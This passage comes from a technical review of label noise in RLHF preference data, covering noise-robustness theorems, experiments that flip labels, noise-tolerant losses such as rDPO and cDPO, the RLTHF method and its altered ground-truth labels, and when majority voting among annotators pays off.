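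Their main result concerns a reward model whose ordering agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where δ and ε are small and ε is below 0.15. It also requires annotators to be accurate enough on all but a share κ of pairs:

annotator accuracy ≥ √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε

The reward model then orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

These conditions are hard to meet. With ε = δ = 0.05, the model must agree with 99.75% of the labels and annotators must be at least 97.3% accurate on most pairs, yet the theorem guarantees only 75% correct ordering, minus κ. Even at the limit of ε = 0.15, annotators must be right about 91% of the time, which requires a margin of about 2.3 under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the majority vote was right on only 71% of the routed sentences. The agreement condition is just as hard to meet, because a reward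 model with a perfect ordering agrees with the labels only as often as the annotators are right.

The theorem therefore says little about routed items, but this doesn't mean that the order fails there. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use weaker conditions:

- Before any noise, people favour the truly better answer of every pair more often than not.
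- Noise flips fewer than half of the labels in each direction, at rates that don't depend on the item.
- Every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

They prove that if a reward model ranks responses in the right order and the starting model leaves room for improvement, the trained model will earn more true reward than the starting model. The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, and it doesn't show how large the improvement will be.

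Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. But this annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better. The flip rate on those pairs is 100%, which exceeds their own limit.

The condition about coverage matters too, because even uniform noise can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With e = 0.2, the model scores A 1.32 above D, B 0.80 above C, and C 0.80 above D. B is then about 1.6 above D, so the model ranks B above A, the best answer, even though it orders all three labelled pairs correctly. Reward models mostly score answers that never appeared in the training data, so they often depend on indirect comparisons like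 these.

### Experiments with added noise

Researchers usually add noise by swapping the labels of a random share of pairs, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls the standard protocol. This simulates uniform noise and adds to whatever errors the dataset already contains.

In the newest of these experiments, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 19,852 pairs and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels. Wang and colleagues trained reward models, used each to pick the best of 20 answers, and had GPT-5 compare that answer with the starting model's ordinary output. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how accurately reward models trained on HH-RLHF predicted its held-out labels. *Beyond Binary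 Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones and tested the reward model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

Two earlier experiments made the errors depend on the item. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped the labels on pairs according to features such as length. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators whose accuracy rose with the margin, so their experiment is the clearest test of difficulty-dependent noise.

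| Study | Noise added | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Uniform: 10, 20, 30% | Win rate against the model trained on unflipped labels | 45.9, 41.7, 34.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Uniform: 0, 20, 40% | Win rate of the best of 20 answers (Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue) | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7% |
| Wu | Uniform: 10, 20, 30, 50% | Fall in reward-model accuracy | 0.9, 2.5, 4.5, 17.4 points |
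| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Uniform: none, half or all of the labels random | RewardBench accuracy | 84.3, 75.7, 53.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Item-dependent: 0, 10, 20, 30, 40% | Accuracy of DPO's implied scores (Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback) | 68.2, 61.8, 58.6, 55.4, 51.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Difficulty-dependent: 5 to 38% wrong | True reward of the best of 500 answers | Smaller gains as errors increase |

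Wu's results fit the formula for uniform noise well. Accuracy hardly fell at first, but the average margin of a small reward model halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and that of a larger one halved at 33%. The formula predicts that a margin of 2 halves at about 20% and a very small margin at 25%. Wu correctly warns that a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the shrinking margin, though this matters less to a developer who uses only the order of the scores.

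The quality of the selected answers also fell. When Wu used the reward models to choose among 64 answers, the choices at 50% noise were no better than random. Wu scored the choices with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, which was also one of the models being tested. That model was bound to score its own choices highly, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit at 0% noise.

Label noise can harm real training more than the formula suggests. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a reward model based on Qwen-3-1.7B had a 63.4% win rate on dialogue when trained without added label flips, but only 43.9% when trained with 40% of labels flipped. Selecting answers with the second model was worse than not selecting, even though uniform noise below 50% should preserve the ranking of answers. Errors already in the labels may be part of the reason. If 30% of the original labels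 were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 46% wrong and almost no signal to learn from.

Item-dependent noise caused the sharpest falls. At 30% noise, accuracy was about 13 points lower in Xu and colleagues' experiment and 4.5 points lower in Wu's, though the data, models and training methods differed. On a second dataset, in which one answer is usually far better, a 10% flip rate cut DPO's win rate over the starting model from 87% to 34%. The falls were sharp partly because Xu and colleagues flipped every pair whose features scored above a threshold, so the errors were systematic and the error rate in that part of the data was 100%, well above one half.

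This experiment is still a poor model of what people find difficult. Xu and colleagues chose features that may make a pair harder to judge, but they set the initial weights on those features at random, so the flipped pairs weren't necessarily the harder ones. They also removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores before adding the noise, and a router would be especially likely to send those pairs to people.

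Sun and colleagues' simulated annotators made most of their errors on close pairs, but they followed the Bradley-Terry formula with varying sharpness, so their disagreement was informative. Standard Bradley-Terry training worked best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, performance fell less with a classifier that predicted separately whether each answer would win.

### Noise-tolerant losses

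If the flip rate is known, a developer can build it into the loss:

loss = −log(e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The model can then learn the original margins, because the formula accounts for the flips. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates e on comparisons held out of training, since an estimate from the training data is too low. It must also assume that e is below one half, because reversing all the scores and replacing e with 1 − e gives the same predictions.

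Robust DPO (rDPO) also needs a known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives its loss as:

loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

The rDPO correction cancels the effect of uniform flips on average, but because it divides by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, it amplifies chance variation as e approaches one half. Label smoothing, or cDPO, instead adds a share e of the reversed label's loss. This prevents overconfidence but further shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. With e = 0.2, a true margin of 2 falls to 0.56, compared with 0.99 for ordinary training. Luo and colleagues tested both methods, giving each the true flip rate. Across the three noise levels, the average win rate was 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for ordinary DPO and 36.8% for cDPO.

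Wang and colleagues use a loss equivalent to the first formula but treat e as a setting to tune. Assuming that everyone would prefer the same answer if there were no noise, they prove that setting e too high does no harm and that one high value can cover noise that varies between items. But on a close pair where people naturally split 62–38 and no labels are flipped, setting e to 0.2 inflates the margin from 0.5 to 0.87, and setting it to 0.4 pushes the margin up without limit, because the loss treats informative disagreement as error. The two answers are still ranked in the right order.

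The symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend don't need a value for e. For these losses, the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to a constant. Uniform flips then multiply the total loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant, which leaves the best scores unchanged. This no longer works if hard items have a higher flip rate than easy ones.

Newer methods try to judge each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie, while Luo and colleagues give less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. In their tests, both methods beat DPO trained on unflipped labels at every noise level, with average win rates of about 54%. But PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, so its success can't have come from identifying the flipped ones. Luo and colleagues' method flagged only about 30% of the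 flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones.

Such methods are weakest on pairs with small margins, which a router tends to select. Luo and colleagues prove that when each pair has one label, with a 50% chance of being flipped, even someone who knew the true scores would have a probability of 1/(1 + exp(|margin|)) of misjudging whether the label was flipped. That probability is 12% at a margin of 2 and 38% at a margin of 0.5.

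## Whether errors on hard items do more damage than errors elsewhere

Routing could harm a model in two ways. A larger share of the labels it collects may be wrong, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The location of the errors could also matter, since 80 wrong labels on the hardest items might do more or less damage than 80 scattered at random.

The two problems need different remedies. If exposure is the problem, the developer should make the routed labels more accurate, for example by asking several people about each item or passing it to an expert. If location matters as well, the remaining errors will do unusual damage, and the developer would then have to change which items the router selects or give hard items less weight in training.

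### A test with matched exposure

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separated the two effects in a simulation. It used three public datasets of numerical measurements, one each for 569 tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope signals (the MAGIC dataset), with the items in each to be sorted into two classes. The learner was logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between the classes. It started with 20 correct labels and added labels in batches of five until it had 120. Uy ran the whole simulation 100 times with different random seeds.

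The learner acquired labels for random items in half of the comparisons and used uncertainty sampling in the other half, picking the items whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. Uncertainty sampling selects items much as a router does, but the model trains only on the acquired labels, as it would if a developer discarded the AI's labels on the easy items.

Uy then added either uniform or difficulty-dependent noise, at average rates of up to 30%. For the difficulty-dependent noise, a separate model (a random forest) estimated each item's probability p of belonging to one class, and Uy defined difficulty as 1 − |2p − 1|. The chance of a wrong label rose linearly with difficulty but stayed below 45%. For example, if the average noise rate is 20% and the average difficulty is 0.3, the easiest possible item has a 10% chance of a wrong label and the hardest has a 42% chance.

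To isolate the effect of where errors fall, Uy needed uniform noise that made the same share of acquired labels wrong. For each run, Uy set the uniform noise rate to the average share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had acquired under difficulty-dependent noise in the other 99 runs. The average shares under the two kinds of noise then matched to within one percentage point.

The results below are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The first two columns of figures cover the whole run from 20 to 120 labels, and the last covers the model trained on 120 labels.

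| Dataset | Lead of uncertainty sampling over random, correct labels | Extra loss of that lead when noise depends on difficulty | Effect of error location at matched exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 1.77 | 0.84 to 1.26, at noise rates from 2.5% to 20% | No reliable effect |
| Banknotes | 1.45 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Telescope signals | 1.09 | No reliable effect | 1.38 better at 10% noise, 1.89 better at 15% |

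Difficulty-dependent noise therefore hurt uncertainty sampling more than uniform noise did on only one of the three datasets. When exposure to errors was matched, Uy found no reliable sign that errors on hard items did extra harm, and in two comparisons they did less harm. Averaged over the whole run, uncertainty sampling did at least as well as random sampling on every dataset, although at 30% noise its lead on the tumour data had disappeared by the end.

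This is evidence against an old worry about selecting uncertain items. Zhao and colleagues warn that a single wrong label can make an aggressive selection rule discard the right hypotheses and concentrate on a poor region. Uy's learner could have failed this way, because it chose each batch using a model trained on the earlier labels, including the wrong ones.

The study is much weaker evidence about reward models because it used artificial noise, a simple learner and no preference data. The noise was also mild, in that no label could have more than a 45% chance of flipping, so the study included no items that most annotators would be expected to get wrong. This limit also narrowed the gap between easy and hard items at high noise rates. At an average of 30%, with the same average difficulty as before, the easiest item would have a 24% chance of a wrong label and the hardest about 43%, which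 isn't far from uniform noise. Uy also matched the average exposure only at 120 labels, so wrong labels may have arrived earlier in one condition than in the other.

One of Uy's secondary results may matter more for reward learning than the main ones. On the telescope data, with every label correct, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the model ranks items, by 2.2 points. With wrongly accepted background signals limited to 10%, the share of real signals the model detected fell by 9.2 points. Developers use reward models mainly to rank answers. If reward models behave the same way, training them only on hard items could worsen their rankings even if every label is correct.

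### Why the learner matters

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) reached a more worrying conclusion for some learners in *Learning with Annotation Noise*. They modeled annotators as all agreeing on easy items and each effectively tossing a coin on hard ones, then calculated how many easy items a learner would get wrong because of the hard items in its training data.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, of which 1,500 are hard, and the learner picks the boundary that contradicts the fewest training labels. In the worst case, the hard items lie in a narrow band beside the correct boundary. If their labels are coin tosses, an excess of 77 labels for the wrong class is only two standard deviations from an even split. The learner can then reduce its training errors by moving the boundary to the far side of the band, even if this misclassifies almost 77 easy items between the old and new boundaries,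 about 0.9% of all easy items. With a million items in the same proportions, the figure would be 0.09%, because chance imbalances grow more slowly than the dataset.

The voted perceptron, a learner that was popular in computational linguistics at the time, doesn't have this protection. It goes through the items one by one and moves its boundary after each misclassification, with a larger move when the item is farther away. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov placed all the hard items far out on one side. About half of them carried the wrong class's label, and each of these could move the boundary a long way. The boundary was therefore in the wrong place most of the time, and the share of misclassified easy items stayed the same as the dataset grew. Their proof simplifies the algorithm by letting the boundary shift but not rotate.

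When a reward model is trained with the log-loss, replacing a correct label with a wrong one changes the gradient on the predicted margin by exactly 1, whether the pair is easy or hard, as it does in the perceptron. The margin is the better answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the model gives the correct label probability p, a correct label pushes the margin up with a gradient of size 1 − p, and a wrong label pushes it down with a gradient of size p, so the difference is always 1. How much that difference affects the model's other scores depends on how much its representations of the two answers differ.

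Two nearly identical poems give the model little to learn from, so a wrong label on them does little harm. A valid proof and a flawed proof with a neater layout differ in ways the model can easily detect, and a wrong label there can teach it to reward neat layout everywhere. Both pairs might have a predicted margin near zero, in which case a router would treat them alike. This may also partly explain why the two studies disagree, since Uy put the most errors near a boundary, while Beigman and Beigman Klebanov put them far from one.

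### Wrong labels on close preference pairs

The most direct test of location on preference data comes from Wu, who reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. In one version these were the pairs with the smallest margins, and in another the pairs with the largest. Wu then counted how often the resulting reward model preferred a different answer from a model trained on the original labels. These are the results for the smaller of the two reward models:

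| Labels reversed | Test pairs on which the preference changed |
|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
| 30%, largest margins | 23% |
| 30%, smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

With exposure fixed at 30%, moving the errors to the closest pairs doubled the damage, leaving the result almost as bad as training on pure noise. The larger model also lost nearly all its signal when the errors fell on close pairs.

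Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas people who guess get about half of them right. The experiment is therefore a good simulation of annotators who are all misled by the same attractive feature, but not of annotators who can't decide.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied milder errors and found that it made almost no difference which items had them. They compared labels flipped at a uniform rate with labels that became less reliable as the true margin shrank. At the same noise rate, their guarantees on the trained model's accuracy are identical for both kinds of error, apart from a term that is negligible in a model with thousands of internal dimensions. They also expect that if each item has its own error rate, only the average will matter.

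This agreement follows partly from their assumptions. Their theory places the examples in two compact clusters, so most examples have similar margins and therefore similar error rates, even when noise depends on the margin. A dataset that mixes obvious pairs with close ones would have more varied margins. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of noise had similar effects. Accuracy held up better on data where the model's representations of the two classes were further apart, so a router that selects poorly separated pairs would lose some of that robustness.

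*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports robustness to errors concentrated on close comparisons. But its labels record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, so the result is indirect evidence about ordinary preference labels.

If errors do gather on hard pairs, training can account for them. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* uses the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the score margin to estimate the chance that each label is flipped. The loss gives a pair less weight as this estimate rises and no weight at 50%. Above 50%, it treats the label as reversed. This can limit the damage from hard pairs, but if most of the pairs a developer sends to annotators are near 50%, the developer will have paid for labels that have little effect on training.

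### How RLTHF uses human labels

RLTHF, short for Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, is a method from Microsoft that spends its whole human budget on pairs the AI seems to have mislabelled. Xu and colleagues describe it as a cycle:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the reward model's score for the rejected answer is subtracted from its score for the chosen one, and the pairs are sorted by the result. At the top of the list the model strongly supports GPT-4o's label, and at the bottom it strongly contradicts it.
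3. The sorted scores form a curve with two bends. Xu and colleagues trust the labels above the upper bend, which they call the elbow, and expect many errors below the lower one, the knee.
4. Near the bottom is a point where the model contradicts a label as strongly as it supports the labels at the elbow. Below that point the method reverses labels automatically. People start labelling from there.
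5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

The method runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 pairs, so people label roughly 1,600 pairs per round and about 9,700 over six rounds, or 6% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labels all the pairs.

On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from a GPT-4o baseline of 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% human labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs added only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

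The choice of pairs may explain less of this than it seems to. RLTHF also repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out many of the AI labels near the knee. When Xu and colleagues switched off both steps but still sent people the targeted pairs, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. The random baseline, as they describe it, only adds human labels to the AI's. A fairer comparison would have applied both steps to the baseline too.

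### What counted as a human label

According to an appendix to the RLTHF paper, Xu and colleagues changed many of the human labels before running their experiments. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the ground truth in all the experiments, both as the "human" annotators' answers and as the key for measuring accuracy.

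Keeping every label that a reward model agrees with and reversing every label it contradicts produces the reward model's own preference on every pair. The experiment therefore used a reward model in place of human annotators, and its labels always matched the answer key. The 89.6% result shows that RLTHF can reproduce one reward model's preferences from a small number of its labels. The experiment doesn't test what happens when human annotators mislabel many of the hard pairs.

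The 6% figure also leaves out the cost of the full set of original human labels, which the reward model that supplied the verdicts was trained on. If a developer bought only 6% of the labels, those labels would still contain their errors.

Xu and colleagues say they made the change because both datasets contain many wrong human labels, which are mixed in on the sorted curve with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The wrong labels would therefore enter the training data and spread through later rounds. They consider this an unfair penalty because they attribute the errors in public datasets to annotators' heavy workload, which RLTHF would reduce. That is plausible for errors caused by haste, but people also mislabel pairs because they can't tell which answer is better, and a lighter workload won't prevent many of those errors. The change removed the problem that premises 2 and 3 describe.

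To check whether the reversals improved the labels, they trained models with DPO on the original and altered labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared these models' answers with those of the model before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
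| RLTHF's labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The HH-RLHF result supports this, though the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could easily be chance. Another explanation is that a reward model's verdicts are more consistent than those of many different people, so a small model can learn them more easily. An AI judge may then prefer the result even if many of the reversed labels had been right. Xu and colleagues also use the altered labels as "full human annotation" when they report that RLTHF does better.

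Wu's experiment reversed a similar share of labels in the same dataset and did severe damage. Both results can be right. Xu and colleagues reversed labels that conflicted with the pattern in the rest of the data, many of which were probably wrong, and judged the outcome by the quality of the answers. Wu reversed labels on close pairs and judged the outcome against the model trained on the original labels.

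With real annotators, including each human label four times in the training data would add to the risk, because it gives the label more weight without adding evidence that it is correct. After six rounds, people have labelled 24% of the quarter of the data that RLTHF works on. Four copies of those labels equal 96% of that quarter's size, and the AI's labels can cover at most the remaining 76% of the pairs, so human labels would make up at least 56% of the training examples. If people were wrong on 30% of the pairs they labelled, about 2,900 wrong labels would appear nearly 11,600 times in total.

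### Whether hard pairs are worth training on

The comparisons so far have assumed that a correct label on a hard pair is worth having, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute for DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained a model on half of a dataset, measured its loss on each pair in the other half, and counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. The difficulty ranking was stable, since models of different sizes learned the same 300 test pairs in a similar order across 40 training runs.

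In tests with four language models and two datasets, models trained without the difficult pairs did better. The largest reported improvement was in Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which rose from 12.5% to 28.9% when the model was trained on only the easier half of the UltraFeedback dataset, in order from easy to hard. Some of that gain came from longer answers, which the method tends to favour, but the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 15.1% to 27.1%.

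Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to pairs that exceed the model's capacity rather than mainly to wrong labels. Part of their evidence is that reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. This result rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong, so reversal wouldn't help even if label noise were a serious problem.

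Gao and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, in which a separate reward model chose which labels to reverse. Reversing them raised Mistral-7B's win rate by only 0.6 points, but the separate model may have missed errors on pairs that are hard to judge. Difficult pairs also did more harm in UltraFeedback, which they note contains mislabelled examples, than in a smaller and cleaner dataset. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the effect.

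Their definition of difficulty makes the two causes hard to separate. The loss is highest when the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, so an easy pair with a wrong label counts as difficult. The loss is only 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, but 2.13 when it scores the rejected answer higher by a margin of 2.

This may help explain an apparently opposite finding. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps between their scores beat five other selection methods. Pairs with small gaps and pairs with high losses are different groups, and a router based on predicted margin selects the ones with small gaps.

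Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to resolve the conflict by assuming access to a perfect reward model, so that they could measure difficulty without a learned model's mistakes. Pairs with large reward gaps consistently trained better reward models and language models than pairs with small gaps, and the easiest 20% often did as well as the full dataset. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the difficulty estimates. If the perfect reward model also supplied the labels, wrong labels can't explain the result, and close pairs are less useful for training even when labeled correctly.

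These findings may not hold for the largest models. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one. The training objective matters too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, finds that close pairs can destabilise training with preference losses such as DPO's, but still contain useful information for a different objective.

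Developers could also drop the uncertain pairs from the training data, an option this work adds to the usual comparisons between human and AI labels. Doing so avoids both the cost of the labels and the errors in them. RLTHF already does something similar when it leaves out AI labels near the knee. Paying people to label the uncertain pairs is worthwhile only if the model trained on their labels beats the one trained without those pairs.

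## Asking several people about each hard item

If hard pairs are worth training on, the developer still has to handle errors in their labels. The developer can use the redundancy in premise 5, such as by asking three or five people about each routed item and keeping the majority's answer. This works well when annotators are usually right and make their errors independently, but neither condition is safe to assume for items that a router picked because they were hard.

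### What each extra vote adds

Suppose an odd number n of people label an item that has two possible labels. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For three votes the formula reduces to 3p² − 2p³. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, built their study of repeated labelling on this formula, which gives the following accuracies:

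| One person | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

A majority vote among three people removes 72% of the errors when each person is 90% accurate, but only 12% when each is 60% accurate. To reach 90% accuracy, a developer needs nine votes per item if each person is right 70% of the time, about 40 if each is right 60% of the time, and about 160 at 55%. Below 50%, extra votes make the label less accurate. If only 30% of annotators would pick the valid proof over the neat but flawed one, a majority vote among nine picks it 10% of the time.

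Extra votes therefore help least on the hardest items, which are the ones routed to people. The pattern is a little different in percentage points, because three votes add the most (9.6 points) when individual accuracy is about 79%. Routed items that people label with 70–80% accuracy are still good candidates for a vote, but items with accuracy close to 50% are expensive to improve this way.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

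The formula assumes that people who are 70% accurate on average are 70% accurate on every item. Suppose instead that they are 80% accurate on 80 of every 100 routed items, and that something misleading in the other 20 reduces their accuracy there to 30%. The average is still 70%, but voting helps much less:

| Votes per item | Every item at 70% | 80 items at 80%, 20 items at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
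| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% |

The ceiling on majority-vote accuracy is the share of items that most annotators get right. A majority of nine votes is slightly more accurate than this because a small group sometimes outvotes the misleading answer by luck, while a large group almost never does. The annotators' errors are correlated because the same items mislead them. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give the extreme case, in which annotators are either all right or all wrong about each item, so voting changes nothing.

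### What voting gained in practice

Jain and colleagues ran two experiments that measured how majority voting affects the accuracy of fact-checking. In one, people rated the 280 routed sentences using web search results and quotations that the AI had found. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 84.5%. In the other, people rated all 1,918 sentences without help. Individual ratings were again right 75.1% of the time, but majority verdicts only 80.6%.

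Both experiments collected between five and seven ratings per sentence on average, though the researchers discarded some from the first experiment to make the comparison fair. If each vote is 75.1% accurate, a majority of five independent votes would be 89.8% accurate, and a majority of three would be 84.5% accurate. On the routed sentences, the majority of five or so real votes was about as accurate as a majority of three independent ones. On the full set, the real votes helped less than three independent ones would have, unless the correct figure for the majority is the 84.7% given in the paper's appendix, in which case the two gains were almost equal.

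A simple router relies on the gain from having unassisted people vote on routed sentences, which neither experiment measured directly. The majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3% of these sentences, and a later unassisted group averaged about 69% individually. Five independent votes at 69% would have reached 82%. The comparison is rough because the later group may have had more practice, which would make the gain from voting look too small. Taken at face value, the figures imply that moving from one rating per sentence to the experiment's average of 5.5 would have required about 1,260 extra ratings and corrected about six more sentences. When people had the search results, voting corrected about 26 more. One possible reason is that the evidence removed misconceptions many people shared, so more of the remaining errors were individual slips, which voting can fix.

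In the mixed-task study by Xu and colleagues, taking the most common of three answers raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% over all items, whereas the two-option formula predicts a fall to 40.3%. Accuracy rose partly because people were usually right on some sources, which the average hides, and partly because many questions had more than two possible answers. Wrong answers to an open question tend to differ from one another, while right answers match. If three people are each right 30% of the time, no two wrong answers match, and three-way splits are settled at random, the group's answer is right 36% of the time, compared with 22% when there are only two options.

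For this reason, the overall gain of 6.4 points is poor evidence that people's errors were independent, and the results for individual sources are more informative. On FACTS Search, where people typed in answers they had looked up, voting raised accuracy from 58.5% to 69.4%. On the records of possible sabotage by AI agents, it lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 42.2%, a difference of one item. On Web of Lies, another deception task, accuracy was 73.3% with or without voting, but three independent votes between two options would have raised it to 82%. Preference pairs also have two options, so in this respect they resemble the deception tasks more than FACTS Search.

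### Another label or another item

On a fixed budget, more votes per item mean fewer items. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the labels are for.

Dorner and Hardt prove that a developer comparing the accuracy of two classifiers should usually collect one label per item. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels, each right 70% of the time, so the developer can label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers to 2q − 1 of its true size, where q is the accuracy of the labels. That is 40% with single labels and 57% with a majority vote of three, so voting makes the measured gap 1.42 times larger. But using a third as many items makes the chance variation in that gap 1.73 times larger, which outweighs the benefit of voting. At any label accuracy, a vote of three never enlarges the gap by more than 1.5 times.

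The full proof covers any odd number of votes if the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels consistently did best.

This advice still holds when accuracy falls with difficulty. The proof allows accuracy to vary between items, as long as it is above 50% on each, and this variation usually weakens the case for voting because of the ceiling described above. The result can fail if annotators' errors favour the worse classifier, because more single labels then make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Voting can fix this when most annotators still get each item right, but not when most are misled. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for developers who need to know a classifier's exact accuracy or whose unlabelled items are expensive.

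For training, the choice between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones depends more on how noisy the labels are. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on 12 datasets, giving every label the same chance of being wrong. On a mushroom dataset, when labels were right 60% of the time, collecting more labels for the same 100 examples produced a better model than adding new examples. When labels were right 80% of the time and the starting set had 50 examples, adding new examples was better. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits and also found that relabelling becomes more important as noise rises.

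Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argue that classifiers often do better with one noisy label per example than with several. They say that worker accuracy, the budget and the expressiveness of the classifier can reverse this. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that at realistic noise levels, fine-tuning language models benefits more from new single-labelled examples than from repeated labels.

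Relabeling noisy routed items does not always make their labels more accurate. The simulations by Sheng and colleagues assume that people are 60% accurate on every item, in which case enough votes will always produce the right label. Suppose instead that people are 90% accurate on half of the items and 30% accurate on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but the majority label is right 59.4% of the time with three votes and 54.9% with nine. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed constant difficulty and call for methods that drop the assumption.

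These studies mostly draw new items from the same pool. A router has already sent people the items on which the AI was least confident, so the AI is more likely to be right about the next one. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, extending human labelling from the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about to roughly 600 would have eliminated the gain over the AI. Even a small improvement from a second opinion on the original 280 would be better than extending labelling beyond that point. A developer who trains only on the human labels faces a different choice, because each new item adds a training example.

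### Choosing which items to relabel

Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items with the most divided votes did worse in the long run than spreading extra labels evenly, even though an even spread wastes some labels on items that everyone agrees about. If people are 60% accurate, a typical item with 1,000 votes will split about 600 to 400. The correct label is then almost certain, but the item keeps getting more labels because its votes are still divided. Meanwhile, an item with three unanimous wrong votes never gets relabeled.

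Their better rule estimates the probability that the current majority is wrong. It starts by assuming that every underlying vote share is equally likely. A two-to-one vote gives a probability of 31%, three unanimous votes give 6%, and a 600-to-400 vote gives almost zero. They then combined this estimate with the uncertainty of the model they were training. When labels were 60% accurate, models trained with the combined rule averaged 79.5% accuracy across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for the even spread.

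That rule is less safe on routed items. When people are evenly divided about an item, more votes won't settle it. A typical split of 55 to 45 after 100 votes still leaves a 16% chance that the majority is wrong, so the rule may keep selecting items that can't be resolved.

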